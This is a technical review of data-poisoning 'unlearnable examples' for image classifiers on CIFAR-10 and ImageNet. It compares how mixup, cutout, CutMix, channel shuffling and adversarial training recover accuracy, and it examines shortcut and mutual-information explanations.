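Except against OPS, cutout never raised accuracy by 5 points or more at the usual budgets, and CutMix never raised it by 9 or more. Mixup raised accuracy by more than 12 points in only three experiments, two on EM and one on REM. Against NTGA, CutMix lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 points in three of the four studies that tested that attack.

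On clean CIFAR-10 images, all three augmentations raised accuracy, by 0.3 to 2.4 points, so a trainer who already uses them has no reason to stop using them on CIFAR-10 unless the images may contain a poison such as NTGA.

### One altered pixel

All three augmentations weaken OPS, CutMix most of all. Liu and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 36.55% without added augmentation, 45.06% with mixup, 67.94% with cutout and 76.40% with CutMix. Qin and colleagues measured a much lower 14.69% without added augmentation, and 49.27%, 52.98% and 64.72% respectively with the three augmentations. The exact gain is uncertain because the baselines differ, but the ranking is the same in both studies. Cutout and CutMix sometimes cover the pixel that OPS alters, but they cannot cover all of the noise when it is spread over the whole image.

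The recovery is still incomplete, as the best score, 76.40%, is 19 points below CutMix's accuracy on clean data. On CIFAR-100, where clean training gives 77.44%, Liu and colleagues found that cutout raised accuracy on OPS images from 23.78% to 57.98% and CutMix raised it to 56.03%. Accuracy was 22.71% with mixup.

Researchers often overlook this exception when they generalise about these augmentations. Qin and colleagues describe the augmentations as ineffective against every poison, although their own OPS results show gains of 35 to 50 points. Zhu and colleagues write that all existing unlearnable examples are highly insensitive to the three augmentations, but they did not include OPS in that test.

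### Larger photographs and other datasets

Two of the five studies also tested mixup, cutout and CutMix on 100 classes of ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger than CIFAR-10 images. Liu and colleagues trained on a fifth of the available images and reached 62.04% on clean data. Qin and colleagues trained on 20,000 images and reached 72.44%.

| Poison | Study | None added (%) | Cutout (%) | CutMix (%) | Mixup (%) |
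|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | Liu and colleagues | 31.52 | 30.42 | 42.98 | 21.44 |
| EM | Qin and colleagues | 2.94 | 4.05 | 4.73 | 4.15 |
| REM | Liu and colleagues | 11.12 | 11.62 | 12.50 | 17.62 |
| REM | Qin and colleagues | 3.66 | 4.13 | 4.78 | 3.94 |
| LSP | Liu and colleagues | 26.32 | 27.64 | 17.22 | 2.5 |
| LSP | Qin and colleagues | 38.52 | 40.56 | 29.78 | 7.85 |
| TAP | Liu and colleagues | 24.64 | 23.00 | 18.72 | 28.62 |

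The LSP results are the strongest evidence that an augmentation can help the poisoner. Without mixup, a network trained on LSP-poisoned ImageNet data keeps about half of its clean accuracy or slightly less. Mixup reduced accuracy from 26.32% to 2.5% in one study and from 38.52% to 7.85% in the other, not far above the 1% expected from guessing. CutMix reduced accuracy by about 9 points in both studies.

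In tests by Liu and colleagues, mixup raised accuracy on clean ImageNet images by about 2 points, so a trainer could easily adopt it without suspecting harm. Mixup also slightly improved accuracy on LSP images from CIFAR-100, which also has a hundred classes, so the number of classes does not explain the collapse.

Only Liu and colleagues found that CutMix greatly increased accuracy against EM, from 31.52% to 42.98%, and their version of the poison was unusually weak. Without added augmentation, Qin and colleagues measured 2.94%, which CutMix raised to just 4.73%, and Huang and colleagues measured 12.20% using noise of up to 16/255. Different noise limits cannot fully explain the differences in accuracy without augmentation, since Qin and colleagues give 8/255 as their limit for EM. The 11-point gain is therefore weak evidence that CutMix works better on large photographs.

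Neither study found much recovery from whole-image noise on the smaller datasets. Mixup produced the highest score for REM on CIFAR-100 in both studies, 15.05% for Liu and colleagues and 10.90% for Qin and colleagues. TAP appears to reach 19.16% in the first study, but the row may be an error, because another accuracy in it is higher than that of clean training and the row closely resembles the CIFAR-10 results. Qin and colleagues also tested EM, REM, LSP and AR on SVHN, a dataset of photographed digits, where no score reached 20% and CutMix lowered accuracy on AR images from 19.23% to 6.71%.

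### Why the studies disagree about mixup

With mixup, REM scores 34.48%, 43.07%, 18.74% or 24.91%, depending on the study. Scores for sample-wise EM vary more, from 27.22% to 58.51%. Without mixup, the scores for each poison lie within 8 points of one another across studies, so the variation with mixup probably isn't fully explained by large differences in noise strength.

The table lists the main training settings in order of training length. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and a cosine schedule reduces it smoothly towards zero.

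| Study | Epochs | Initial learning rate | Schedule | EM with mixup (%) | REM with mixup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 60 | 0.025 | cosine | 58.51 | not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | 60 | 0.025 | cosine | 32.83 | 34.48 |
| Qin and colleagues | 60 | 0.1 | halved every 100 epochs | 31.14 | 43.07 |
| Liu, Chen and Zhang | 100 | 0.1 | cosine | 48.26 | 24.91 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 200 | 0.5 | cosine | 27.22 | 18.74 |

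Training length could explain why the REM results differ. The two 60-epoch studies have the highest scores, followed by the 100-epoch study and then the 200-epoch study. With longer training, a network may lose what it learned early, as happened with class-wise random noise.

EM does not follow this pattern. Its score after 100 epochs is well above two of the three scores after 60. Liu and colleagues made the noise with Huang and colleagues' published code and used the same network, number of epochs, initial learning rate and schedule as they did, but the two groups' mixup scores differ by almost 26 points.

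The learning rate may have affected Qin and colleagues' results. Their paper gives three different training lengths for CIFAR-10: 200 epochs in the main text, 50 in the general settings and 60 in the settings for mixup, cutout and CutMix. If 60 is correct, training ended before the learning rate first dropped. Accuracy can then swing from one epoch to the next, so the 43.07% for REM may partly reflect when training stopped.

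Differences in mixup settings are another likely cause, because the studies agree much better on the other two augmentations. For sample-wise EM, their scores span about 5 points with cutout, 7 with CutMix and 31 with mixup. A small value of mixup's parameter α, for example, leaves most images almost unmixed. Huang and colleagues describe mixing random pairs but do not give α, and Qin and colleagues list only the number of epochs for mixup.

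None of the five results tables shows how much the scores vary between repeated runs, so chance may account for some of the gap. Liu, Chen and Zhang also note that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate unlearnability. The highest mixup score is still 36 points below clean accuracy, and a trainer cannot rely on the higher mixup scores until someone varies α and training length on the same poisoned images.

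### Other routine augmentations

Liu, Chen and Zhang also tested several other augmentations on CIFAR-10. Perspective distortion makes an image look as if it were photographed from an angle. Channel shuffling reorders the red, green and blue values. The researchers combined each method in the last three columns with crops and flips.

| Poison | No augmentation (%) | Crops and flips (%) | Rotation (%) | Perspective (%) | Channel shuffling (%) |
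|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 83.93 | 91.45 | 92.05 | 93.38 | 91.99 |
| EM | 21.43 | 24.82 | 28.67 | 29.77 | 57.64 |
| REM | 21.36 | 23.24 | 22.71 | 26.16 | 64.37 |
| LSP | 16.06 | 23.92 | 23.67 | 25.28 | 73.04 |
| NTGA | 27.60 | 30.22 | 29.45 | 31.42 | 56.21 |
| TAP | 35.90 | 19.11 | 21.18 | 21.47 | 13.56 |
| SEP | 28.43 | 8.94 | 19.68 | 23.70 | 9.80 |
| AR | 16.89 | 17.57 | 11.31 | 13.40 | 14.25 |
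| PIL | 14.70 | 12.87 | 18.15 | 19.30 | 10.88 |

Channel shuffling works far better than mixup, cutout or CutMix against EM, REM, LSP and NTGA, and it does not lower accuracy on clean images. Converting images to grayscale, which also removes colour differences, helps against the same four poisons. Channel shuffling fails against TAP, SEP, AR and PIL, with accuracy below 15% on each. Rotation and perspective distortion recover little accuracy against any of these poisons, although both make SEP less harmful than it is with crops and flips alone.

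Crops and flips can strengthen a poison. A network trained on TAP images scored 35.90% without augmentation and 19.11% with crops and flips. For SEP, accuracy fell from 28.43% to 8.94%. The same augmentations raised clean accuracy by 7.5 points.

Liu, Chen and Zhang also tested CUDA, which makes its noise by filtering each image. The original method doesn't limit the size of its changes, so they capped them at 8/255 for a fair comparison. At that limit CUDA hardly works as a poison, and accuracy with crops and flips was 87.45%. Mixup gave 89.05%, cutout 85.8% and CutMix 81.34%.

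### Images with different labels

In all of these experiments, the trainer sorts the images into the same classes as the poisoner. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) tests what happens when the trainer uses other classes, for example labelling a picture "animal" where the poisoner expected "cat". The researchers used labels predicted by an ImageNet model to make EM, TAP, LSP and Deep Confuse noise for CIFAR-10 images. This noise did not prevent a network from learning the original ten CIFAR-10 classes. A trainer with different labels may therefore not need mixup or any other defence against these poisons.

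The researchers designed a label-free poison for this situation. The poisoner passes the images through a surrogate model, such as CLIP's image encoder, which was trained on more than 400 million image-text pairs. K-means, a standard clustering method, then groups images with similar internal representations. For each group, a small generator network produces one perturbation that moves the representations of all the group's images towards the centre of a different group.

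Every image in a group receives the same noise, as every image in a class does with class-wise EM. Mixup raised accuracy on class-wise EM by only about a point in Huang and colleagues' experiments, so it may also do little against this noise. The comparison is imperfect because the groups need not match the trainer's classes, so images from one class may carry several patterns. Fast AutoAugment worked much better on EM when each class had two patterns.

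## Why mixing and erasing leave the shortcut intact

Mixup, cutout and CutMix probably recover so little accuracy because the noise in most poisons is a simple signal that survives them. Even a linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of pixel values, can sort most perturbations by class almost perfectly. When mixup blends two perturbations, it blends their scores in the same proportions as the labels, so a network can keep using the noise instead of the picture.

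### Sorting the noise with a linear classifier

Yu and colleagues took CIFAR-10 perturbations from Deep Confuse, NTGA, error-minimizing noise (EM) and adversarial examples, gave each perturbation the label of its image, and trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone. The classifier reached 91.5% training accuracy on untargeted adversarial examples and 100% on all the others, compared with 49.9% on clean images.

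The large number of pixel values does not explain these scores. A linear classifier can usually split random points into two arbitrary groups only if there are fewer than about twice as many points as input values. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the limit is about 6,100 points, well below the 50,000 training images.

Yu and colleagues then designed noise to be linearly separable. These linearly separable perturbations (LSP) did slightly more damage than EM, and the team concluded that linear separability is enough to make a poison work.

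One of the researchers' own experiments counts against that conclusion. When they gave every pixel its own random number instead of using LSP's 8-by-8 blocks, networks trained with crops and flips kept high test accuracy, even though the noise was still separable. They suggest that the blocks matter because neighbouring pixels also resemble each other in natural images. Another possible reason is that a random crop shifts fine noise out of alignment, while a shifted 8-by-8 block still overlaps most of its old position. Mixup, cutout and CutMix do not shift the image, so they would not cause this misalignment.

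The separability of the noise also differs from that of the poisoned images, and the trainer has only the poisoned images. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, and Zhu and colleagues measured both. The table gives the training accuracy of a linear classifier on each.

| Poison | Noise alone, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (%) | Noise alone, Zhu and colleagues (%) | Poisoned images, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (%) | Poisoned images, Zhu and colleagues (%) |
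|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 53.94 | 47.99 |
| EM | 100 | 99.32 | 100 | 99.37 |
| LSP | 100 | not tested | 100 | not tested |
| OPS | 100 | not tested | 100 | not tested |
| REM | 100 | 92.97 | 77.21 | 81.46 |
| NTGA | 100 | 99.94 | 31.48 | 95.02 |
| TAP | 100 | 86.53 | 62.40 | 56.96 |
| AR | 39.58 | 42.09 | 53.97 | 48.13 |

A linear classifier can predict the label from the whole poisoned image for EM, LSP and the one-pixel shortcut (OPS). For targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP), it can predict the label from the noise alone but mostly not from the whole image, because the underlying picture interferes. The studies disagree sharply about NTGA images, so those images are poor evidence either way.

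### Mixup blends the noise and the label alike

A short calculation shows why blending need not remove a linear shortcut. It is an illustration, not a published theorem. Suppose a linear map W turns every perturbation into its label exactly, so that Wδᵢ = yᵢ. Mixup blends two poisoned images, and therefore also blends their perturbations:

W(λδᵢ + (1 − λ)δⱼ) = λWδᵢ + (1 − λ)Wδⱼ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ = ỹ.

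The blended noise matches exactly the mixed label that mixup trains the network to predict. If the cat image has weight 0.7 and the lorry image 0.3, the blended noise scores 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for lorry. Mixing makes each image's noise fainter, but it fades the image itself by the same factor. Every image is poisoned, so there is no clean partner to dilute the noise, as there usually is when only 1% of the images are poisoned.

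The calculation assumes more than the experiments establish. It requires W's scores to equal the label, but linear separability means only that the correct class gets the highest score. W must also either ignore the pictures or read the label from picture and noise together, which the table supports for EM, LSP and OPS but not for TAP. The usual training loss also needs probabilities, so later layers of the network would have to convert the scores into probabilities.

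The calculation also shows only that a shortcut remains available, not that training will find it. Yu and colleagues found that mixup raised accuracy to 57.4% on EM images and 39.5% on LSP images, although both kinds of noise are perfectly separable. CutMix gave 32.3% and 17.7%, and cutout 18.9% and 10.6%. They trained for 100 epochs with the settings from the original augmentation papers, which for mixup on CIFAR-10 means α = 1. Their mixup score on EM images is close to the 58.51% that Huang and colleagues found, so weaker mixing is a more likely reason for the lower scores elsewhere.

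Blending also makes the pictures harder to recognise. If the noise stays just as easy to detect, a network is more likely to rely on it. This may be why mixup made LSP so much more damaging on ImageNet.

### CutMix and cutout leave most of the pattern

CutMix has the same weakness when the noise is spread evenly over the image. A linear score is a sum over pixels, so if every part of the pattern contributes equally, a region's contribution is proportional to its area. Suppose a piece of the lorry image covers a quarter of the cat image. The remaining cat noise contributes 0.75 to the cat score, and the pasted lorry noise contributes 0.25 to the lorry score. CutMix uses the same weights in its label, so the noise again predicts the label exactly. Real patterns are not perfectly even, so in practice the match is approximate.

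Cutout's usual 16-by-16 square hides at most a quarter of a CIFAR image, and about 19% on average if its centre is equally likely to be any pixel. An evenly spread pattern therefore keeps at least three quarters of its score for the correct class, while the scores for the other classes stay at zero. The network can still classify every training image from the pattern alone.

### Why a single pixel is different

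OPS puts its whole signal in one pixel, which cutout either hides completely or leaves unchanged. Cutout hides a pixel at least eight pixels from every edge when the square's centre falls on one of 256 positions out of 1,024, or 25% of the time. It hides a corner pixel only 6 to 8% of the time.

Ignoring crops, cutout would hide a central pixel of a given image about 15 times over 60 epochs, and a corner pixel about four times. Each time, the image has its full label but no shortcut, so the network can lower its loss only by learning from the picture.

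CutMix interferes with OPS even when the pixel survives. OPS gives each class its own pixel position and colour. When a piece of the lorry image covers a quarter of the cat image, the result may contain both classes' pixels, only one of them, or neither. The label is 0.75 cat and 0.25 lorry in every case, so the network cannot work out the proportions from those pixels. It has to use the rest of the image, which fits the finding that CutMix recovers more accuracy than cutout on CIFAR-10.

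Mixup never hides the pixel but can make it hard to recognise. Blending a colour value of 255 at weight 0.7 with a black pixel gives about 178, a value many ordinary pixels have. This could explain why mixup helps somewhat against OPS, even though a linear classifier classifies the unblended images perfectly.

### Noise that a linear classifier cannot sort

A poison can work without being linearly separable. A linear classifier fits only 39.58% of autoregressive (AR) perturbations, a smaller share than it fits of clean images, yet AR lowers a ResNet-18's accuracy to about 12%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that a simple two-layer convolutional network can still classify the noise, and they suggest that effective noise is better described as simple than as linearly separable.

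The arguments about mixing can be adapted to AR noise. Each value of the noise is a weighted sum of its neighbours, with weights that depend on the class. A small filter that subtracts the "cat" weighted sum from each value therefore outputs zero everywhere on cat noise, but usually not on other noise.

- **Mixup:** In a blend of 0.7 cat and 0.3 lorry, the cat filter cancels the cat part and responds to the lorry part at 0.3 of its strength. The lorry filter responds to the cat part at 0.7. The strengths of the two responses therefore still carry information about the label.
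- **CutMix:** The cat filter outputs zero across the cat's area and the lorry filter across the lorry's, except along the seam. The two areas match the weights in the label.
- **Cutout:** The cat filter still outputs zero in every window outside the square.

The content of a real image also contributes to each filter's response, so this is again an illustration. But it fits the measurements, in which none of the three augmentations helped against AR.

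Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tested the common belief that poisoned networks learn only shortcuts. They saved a ResNet-18 after every epoch of training on poisoned images, then retrained only the last layer of each saved network on 5,000 clean images. An untrained network reached 35.97% accuracy this way. The best saved network reached 69.99% for TAP, 58.73% for AR and 43.31% for LSP, but only 39.56% for sample-wise EM and 34.09% for class-wise EM.

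Networks trained on TAP or AR images therefore learn a good deal about the images, although their final predictions do not show it. With AR, the useful features appear in the first epochs and later training damages them, while with TAP they keep improving. The shortcut explanation fits EM best, because networks trained on EM images retain almost no useful features.

### Why linear classifiers suffer less

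Zhu and colleagues also object that if poisons work by offering a linear shortcut, they should badly mislead a linear classifier, but they do not. The table shows test accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. GUE is a poison based on game theory, and MI-UE is Zhu and colleagues' own poison.

| Training data | Linear classifier (%) | Two-layer network (%) | ResNet-18 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 39.13 | 56.15 | 94.45 |
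| EM | 32.09 | 32.50 | 24.17 |
| REM | 34.37 | 47.37 | 22.94 |
| GUE | 33.41 | 22.08 | 12.04 |
| MI-UE | 36.60 | 17.82 | 9.95 |

The linear classifier loses at most about 7 points, while the ResNet-18 loses at least 70. Linear separability alone cannot explain this difference.

The training settings may partly explain this. Zhu and colleagues measured separability without crops and flips, but used both when training models for their accuracy tests. A linear classifier has a separate weight for each pixel position, so a shifted or mirrored pattern no longer matches its weights. A ResNet applies the same small filters across the whole image and can recognise a pattern that has moved. This can't be the full explanation, because the two-layer network also has separate weights for each position, yet its accuracy still falls to 17.82% on MI-UE.

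### The mutual-information account

Zhu and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the features that a network extracts from an image before its last layer. Let Z be the features of a clean image and Z′ those of its poisoned version. Their mutual information measures how much one reveals about the other:

I(Z, Z′) = ∫ p(z, z′) log [ p(z, z′) / (p(z) p(z′)) ] dz dz′.

It is zero when Z and Z′ are independent. According to Zhu and colleagues, effective poisons work by reducing it, so what a network learns from poisoned images carries over poorly to clean ones.

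Mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers, so the researchers projected the features onto 2,000 random directions and averaged the mutual information estimated along each one. The estimate was 0.7122 for clean data, 0.6747 with random noise, 0.6400 with EM, 0.5622 with AR and 0.4969 with MI-UE. Three other estimators showed the same trend.

Poisons with a larger drop in mutual information also tended to have a larger drop in accuracy (rank correlation 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings). The linear separability of the noise was almost uncorrelated with the drop in accuracy (0.03).

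That comparison overstates the advantage of mutual information. The 0.78 includes harmless random noise as a tenth case, while the 0.03 for separability does not. On the same nine poisons, the published figures give a correlation of 0.70 for mutual information, which falls to 0.57 without MI-UE, a poison the researchers designed to reduce mutual information. The low correlation for separability is also weaker evidence than it seems, because six of the nine score between 96.66% and 100%, so tiny differences decide their order.

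Zhu and colleagues found stronger support by changing the poisons. When they added a term to EM that also reduces mutual information, test accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. The same change lowered accuracy on TAP images from 11.21% to 10.01%.

Their results under defences are mixed. EM reduced mutual information by 0.0772 with cutout and 0.0722 without it, which is consistent with cutout's failure as a defence. With adversarial training the reduction was similar, at 0.0731, but accuracy was only half a point lower than with clean data, so the size of the reduction alone does not determine the harm.

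The theory behind the account depends on Gaussian assumptions. Zhu and colleagues assume that the clean features of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and that poisoning adds a Gaussian shift. With some further conditions, they derive

R_clean ≤ R_poisoned − 4I(Z, Z′) + 4H(Y) + ½d,

where R is the expected error on each kind of data, H(Y) is the entropy of the labels (a measure of their unpredictability) and d measures how far apart the two sets of features are. Lower mutual information raises this upper limit on the clean error, but a higher limit does not force the error itself to rise. For ten equally common classes, 4H(Y) is about 9.2, so the limit stays above 100% error unless the mutual information exceeds about 2. The estimates are all below 0.72, though averages over single directions are not directly comparable with the quantity in the formula.

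A second theorem shows that if the poisoned features of each class are close to Gaussian, packing them more tightly lowers an upper bound on mutual information. MI-UE is built on this idea. Zhu and colleagues argue that normalisation layers in modern networks make the Gaussian assumption reasonable, and that MI-UE does not need it to hold strictly.

The two accounts may describe the same process. A network that relies on a shortcut produces similar features for all poisoned images of a class, whatever they show. Those features then contain little information about the clean images, so low mutual information could be a result of shortcut learning rather than a separate cause.

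### Theory of cutout and CutMix

The theory in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) does not model a poison. Oh and Yun study a two-layer convolutional network with two classes. Each image consists of separate patches. One patch contains a feature that depends on the label, such as a cat's face or tail, and the rest contain noise independent of the label. Some features are common, some rare and some extremely rare.

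With ordinary training, the network learns the common features and then memorises strong noise to fit the remaining images. Cutout sometimes removes that noise, so the network also learns the rare features. With CutMix, it learns even the extremely rare ones. If common, rare and extremely rare features appear in 80%, 15% and 5% of images, the theorems imply test accuracies of about 90% for ordinary training, 97.5% for cutout and nearly 100% for CutMix.

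A poison breaks the model's central assumption that noise is independent of the label. In this model, the poison would act like a very common feature that is absent at test time, and the theorems don't rule out a network learning it. Oh and Yun also show that, at CutMix's optimum, every patch of a training image contributes equally to the output, including patches that contain only noise. CutMix might therefore teach a network to use both the picture and a poison confined to one patch, which would fit the results on OPS. The model gives no reason to expect the same benefit when noise covers the whole image, since no patch then contains the picture without the poison.

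## The case for adversarial training: its guarantee, results and price

Adversarial training has a mathematical guarantee that holds even when the poisoner has changed every image. Training a network to withstand changes to the poisoned images at least as large as the poisoner's also limits its error on the clean images. On CIFAR-10, this restores accuracy to about 83–85% against most poisons. However, it lowers accuracy on clean data by about nine points and takes several times as much computation as standard training.

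### One training step

Researchers developed adversarial training to protect finished models from adversarial examples, which are test images that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. For each training image, the trainer looks for the small change that raises the network's loss the most, then trains the network to classify the changed image correctly. Let x̂ᵢ = xᵢ + δᵢ be a poisoned image and let r be the radius, the largest change the trainer allows. The objective is

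minimise over θ: Σᵢ max L( f(x̂ᵢ + aᵢ; θ), yᵢ ), with the maximum taken over every aᵢ such that ‖aᵢ‖ ≤ r.

The trainer chooses the perturbation aᵢ and does not need to know the poison δᵢ. AT-8 means adversarial training with r = 8/255 in the L-infinity norm.

Nobody can find the exact maximum for a large neural network in reasonable time, so trainers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). With the settings of Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, one training step works as follows:

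1. The trainer adds a random perturbation a, no larger than r, to the image.
2. The trainer computes how the loss changes with each pixel value and moves every value by r/5 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value has moved more than r from the poisoned image, the trainer cuts it back to r.
4. The trainer carries out steps 2 and 3 seven times in all.
5. The trainer updates the network's parameters on the resulting image with its original label.

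In the L-infinity norm, steps 2 and 3 amount to

a ← clip( a + (r/5) × sign(∇ₐ L( f(x̂ + a; θ), y )), −r, r ).

Suppose a pixel in the poisoned image has the value 120 and r is 8, so each step moves it by 1.6. If the random start puts it at 123 and a higher value keeps raising the loss, the first three steps move it to 124.6, 126.2 and 127.8. The fourth would take it to 129.4, so the trainer cuts it back to the limit of 128.

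### The guarantee

Tao and colleagues compare two kinds of risk. The ordinary risk R(f, D) is the average loss of a classifier f on images from the clean distribution D. The adversarial risk R_adv(f, D̂) is its average loss on images from the poisoned distribution D̂ after the worst perturbation within the radius. If the poisoner moves no image by more than ε, keeps the labels, and r is at least ε, then for every classifier f

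R(f, D) ≤ R_adv(f, D̂).

The proof takes a few lines. Take any clean image x and its poisoned version x̂ = x + δ. The perturbation a = −δ has the same size as δ, so it lies within the trainer's radius, and it turns x̂ back into x. The worst perturbation must do at least as much damage as this one:

L( f(x), y ) = L( f(x̂ − δ), y ) ≤ max L( f(x̂ + a), y ), over all ‖a‖ ≤ r.

Averaging both sides over all images gives the theorem.

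Tao and colleagues state the result for whole distributions, using the ∞-Wasserstein distance. Two distributions are within ε of each other if one can be turned into the other without moving any image by more than ε or changing any label. This distance is symmetric, so if the poisoned distribution lies within ε of the clean one, the clean one also lies within ε of the poisoned one. The ordinary risk on clean data therefore cannot exceed the risk on the worst distribution within ε of the poisoned data. That worst-case risk is the adversarial risk on the poisoned data, because the worst distribution moves each image to its own worst point.

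The theorem holds however the poisoner computed the noise and whichever network the trainer uses, so it also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within the budget. Mixup and CutMix have no comparable guarantee, because the image versions they train the network to classify correctly don't include the clean original.

### Limits of the guarantee

The bound can be loose. If a network misclassifies 40% of poisoned images under the worst perturbations, the theorem guarantees only that its clean error is at most 40%. The guarantee is useful only if the trainer can make the adversarial risk small, which some poisons make difficult. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy after adversarial training on its poisoned images, 21.5% below training on the originals. Adversarial training itself probably accounts for part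 of that gap, since the comparison is with standard training on clean data.

PGD also only approximates the worst-case loss. The loss the trainer measures may be lower than the true maximum, so it is not a proven upper limit on the clean loss. Tao and colleagues suggest replacing PGD with certified training, which computes a provable limit on the effect of any perturbation within the radius.

A finite training set weakens the guarantee further. A low worst-case loss on 50,000 poisoned training images ensures a low loss on their 50,000 clean originals, but not on new images. The theorem covers new images only if the adversarial risk is low across the whole poisoned distribution. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their defence relies on generalisation and call for an analysis of the error this can introduce.

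The trainer must also choose the right norm. An L2 budget of 1 lets a poisoner move a single colour value from 0 to 255, which is far outside an L-infinity radius of 8/255. Conversely, covering every L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 on a 32 by 32 colour image requires an L2 radius of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The one-pixel shortcut (OPS) changes a single pixel by more than the L-infinity radius allows, and in tests by Liu and colleagues, adversarial training left accuracy at 14.41% against it.

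Another experiment by Tao and colleagues shows how much the choice of allowed changes can matter. It uses a dataset in which each image has a handwritten digit above a photograph. The digit is always 0 above a car and 1 above a lorry, so a network can ignore the photograph. A standard VGG-16 network scored 99.9% on test images with the same pairing, but 49.1% when the researchers randomised the digits. An earlier attempt at adversarial training, which allowed every pixel value to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, scored 51.6% on the randomised images.

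Tao and colleagues instead let the digit's pixels change by any amount and kept the photograph fixed. Accuracy on the randomised images rose to 91.2%. This shows that adversarial training can remove even a very obvious shortcut, but the researchers knew where the shortcut was, which someone training on scraped images usually doesn't know.

### Why adversarial training discourages shortcuts

Tao and colleagues explain the mechanism with a simplified model of two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has one strong feature with mean y and many weak features with mean ηy, where η is small. Every feature has noise with standard deviation σ. Together, the weak features carry useful information about the class, but each one's mean is small enough for the poisoner to reverse its sign.

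Suppose the poisoner and the trainer can each shift every feature by 2η. The poisoner can change the average of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so that it points to the wrong class. This resembles targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP). The poisoner can instead raise the average to 3ηy, so that the classifier relies too much on the weak features. This resembles error-minimizing noise (EM).

The best ordinary classifier gives each feature a weight equal to its average in the training data. An adversarially trained linear classifier first moves each average towards zero by 2η, because the worst perturbation can remove that much of the signal. Reversed weak features then have a weight of zero, and exaggerated ones return from 3η to their original weight, η. With 10,000 weak features, η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the model gives these accuracies on clean data:

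| Training data | Ordinary training (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| Weak features reversed | 50.0 | 84.1 |
| Weak features exaggerated | 89.7 | 92.1 |

The first row also shows that the defence lowers accuracy by 8 points in this model when there is no poison. The trainer cannot tell whether a weak feature is genuine, so adversarial training suppresses the weak features of clean data as well.

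Under the model, adversarial training should do better on exaggerated features than on clean data, by 8 points in this example. The advantage was much smaller in one of the team's CIFAR-10 experiments, which used sample-wise error-minimizing noise from a surrogate already trained on clean data. Adversarial training reached 86.74% accuracy with this noise, compared with 85.18% on clean images. Liu and colleagues found no such advantage for the same kind of noise, with 84.91% on poisoned images and 84.99% on clean ones. A real network, unlike the model, is not linear, and a difference of 1.6 points from a single run may be chance.

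### Results when the radius matches the poison

Early experiments supported the theory. In 2021, Huang and colleagues reached about 85% accuracy on EM images with adversarial training, compared with 58.51% with mixup. Adversarial training worked on both sample-wise and class-wise EM, whereas mixup had recovered almost no accuracy on class-wise noise. Adversarial training's accuracy was still about 10 points below the 94.95% that ordinary training reached on clean data.

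In the same year, Tao and colleagues tested six poisons on CIFAR-10 using a ResNet-18, each with a budget of 8/255. The table includes training with random noise within the same radius and friendly adversarial training (FAT), which stops searching soon after the network misclassifies the image. "Adversarial" noise, as in TAP, makes a surrogate predict a wrong class, and "helpful" noise makes it predict the right class more easily.

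| Training data | Ordinary training (%) | Random noise (%) | Adversarial training (%) | FAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.62 | 94.26 | 85.18 | 87.43 |
| Deep Confuse | 15.76 | 17.10 | 82.84 | 85.51 |
| Adversarial, sample-wise | 15.70 | 17.32 | 84.18 | 86.05 |
| Helpful, sample-wise | 61.35 | 63.36 | 86.74 | 88.98 |
| Adversarial, class-wise | 9.40 | 10.52 | 86.37 | 84.39 |
| Helpful, class-wise | 13.58 | 14.37 | 83.18 | 84.22 |
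| Random, class-wise | 10.12 | 27.56 | 84.57 | 87.78 |

Adversarial training brought accuracy to within 2.4 points of its own score on clean data for every poison. Random noise barely helped, except against class-wise random patterns, where accuracy was still under 28%. The benefit of adversarial training therefore comes from searching for harmful perturbations, not simply from changing the images during training.

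The team also found large improvements with VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 under an L2 budget of 0.5, so the benefit is not limited to one network or one norm. However, they ran each experiment only once, which makes differences of a point or two between the poisons or between the two forms of adversarial training uncertain.

Liu and colleagues tested a wider range of poisons in 2023. Adversarial training reached between 76.38% and 84.91% accuracy on ten of the twelve, compared with 84.99% on clean data. Eight of those ten scores were above 82%. The other two were 78.00% on Deep Confuse and 76.38% on ShortcutGen, a poison whose noise comes from a trained generator network. The two exceptions were OPS and NTGA, with accuracy on NTGA at 70.05%.

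The NTGA result may reflect an unusual version of the poison. No countermeasure in that study exceeded 74.32% on its NTGA images, but Zhu and colleagues later measured 84.22% on NTGA images with AT-8.

Adversarial training can also lower accuracy when a poison is weak. In tests by Liu and colleagues, accuracy under the TensorClog poison was 88.70% without a defence and 84.55% with adversarial training, because the defence itself reduced accuracy more than the poison did.

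In the most recent comparison, Zhu and colleagues' 2026 tests on CIFAR-10, AT-8 reached 84.57% accuracy on EM images, 82.70% on TAP, 84.54% on autoregressive noise (AR) and 84.22% on NTGA, compared with 85.10% on clean data. The earlier result still holds for these older poisons. At most 2.4 points of the remaining loss come from the poison, and more than 9 come from the defence. Newer poisons designed to survive adversarial training do more damage, and MI-UE reduced accuracy under AT-8 to 70.56%.

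### The price of a larger radius

A trainer who expects small perturbations can use a smaller radius to keep more accuracy on clean data. Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with four radii on the same poisons.

| Training data | Standard training (%) | AT-2 (%) | AT-4 (%) | AT-6 (%) | AT-8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45 | 91.95 | 89.77 | 87.54 | 85.10 |
| AR | 17.41 | 92.45 | 89.81 | 87.09 | 84.54 |
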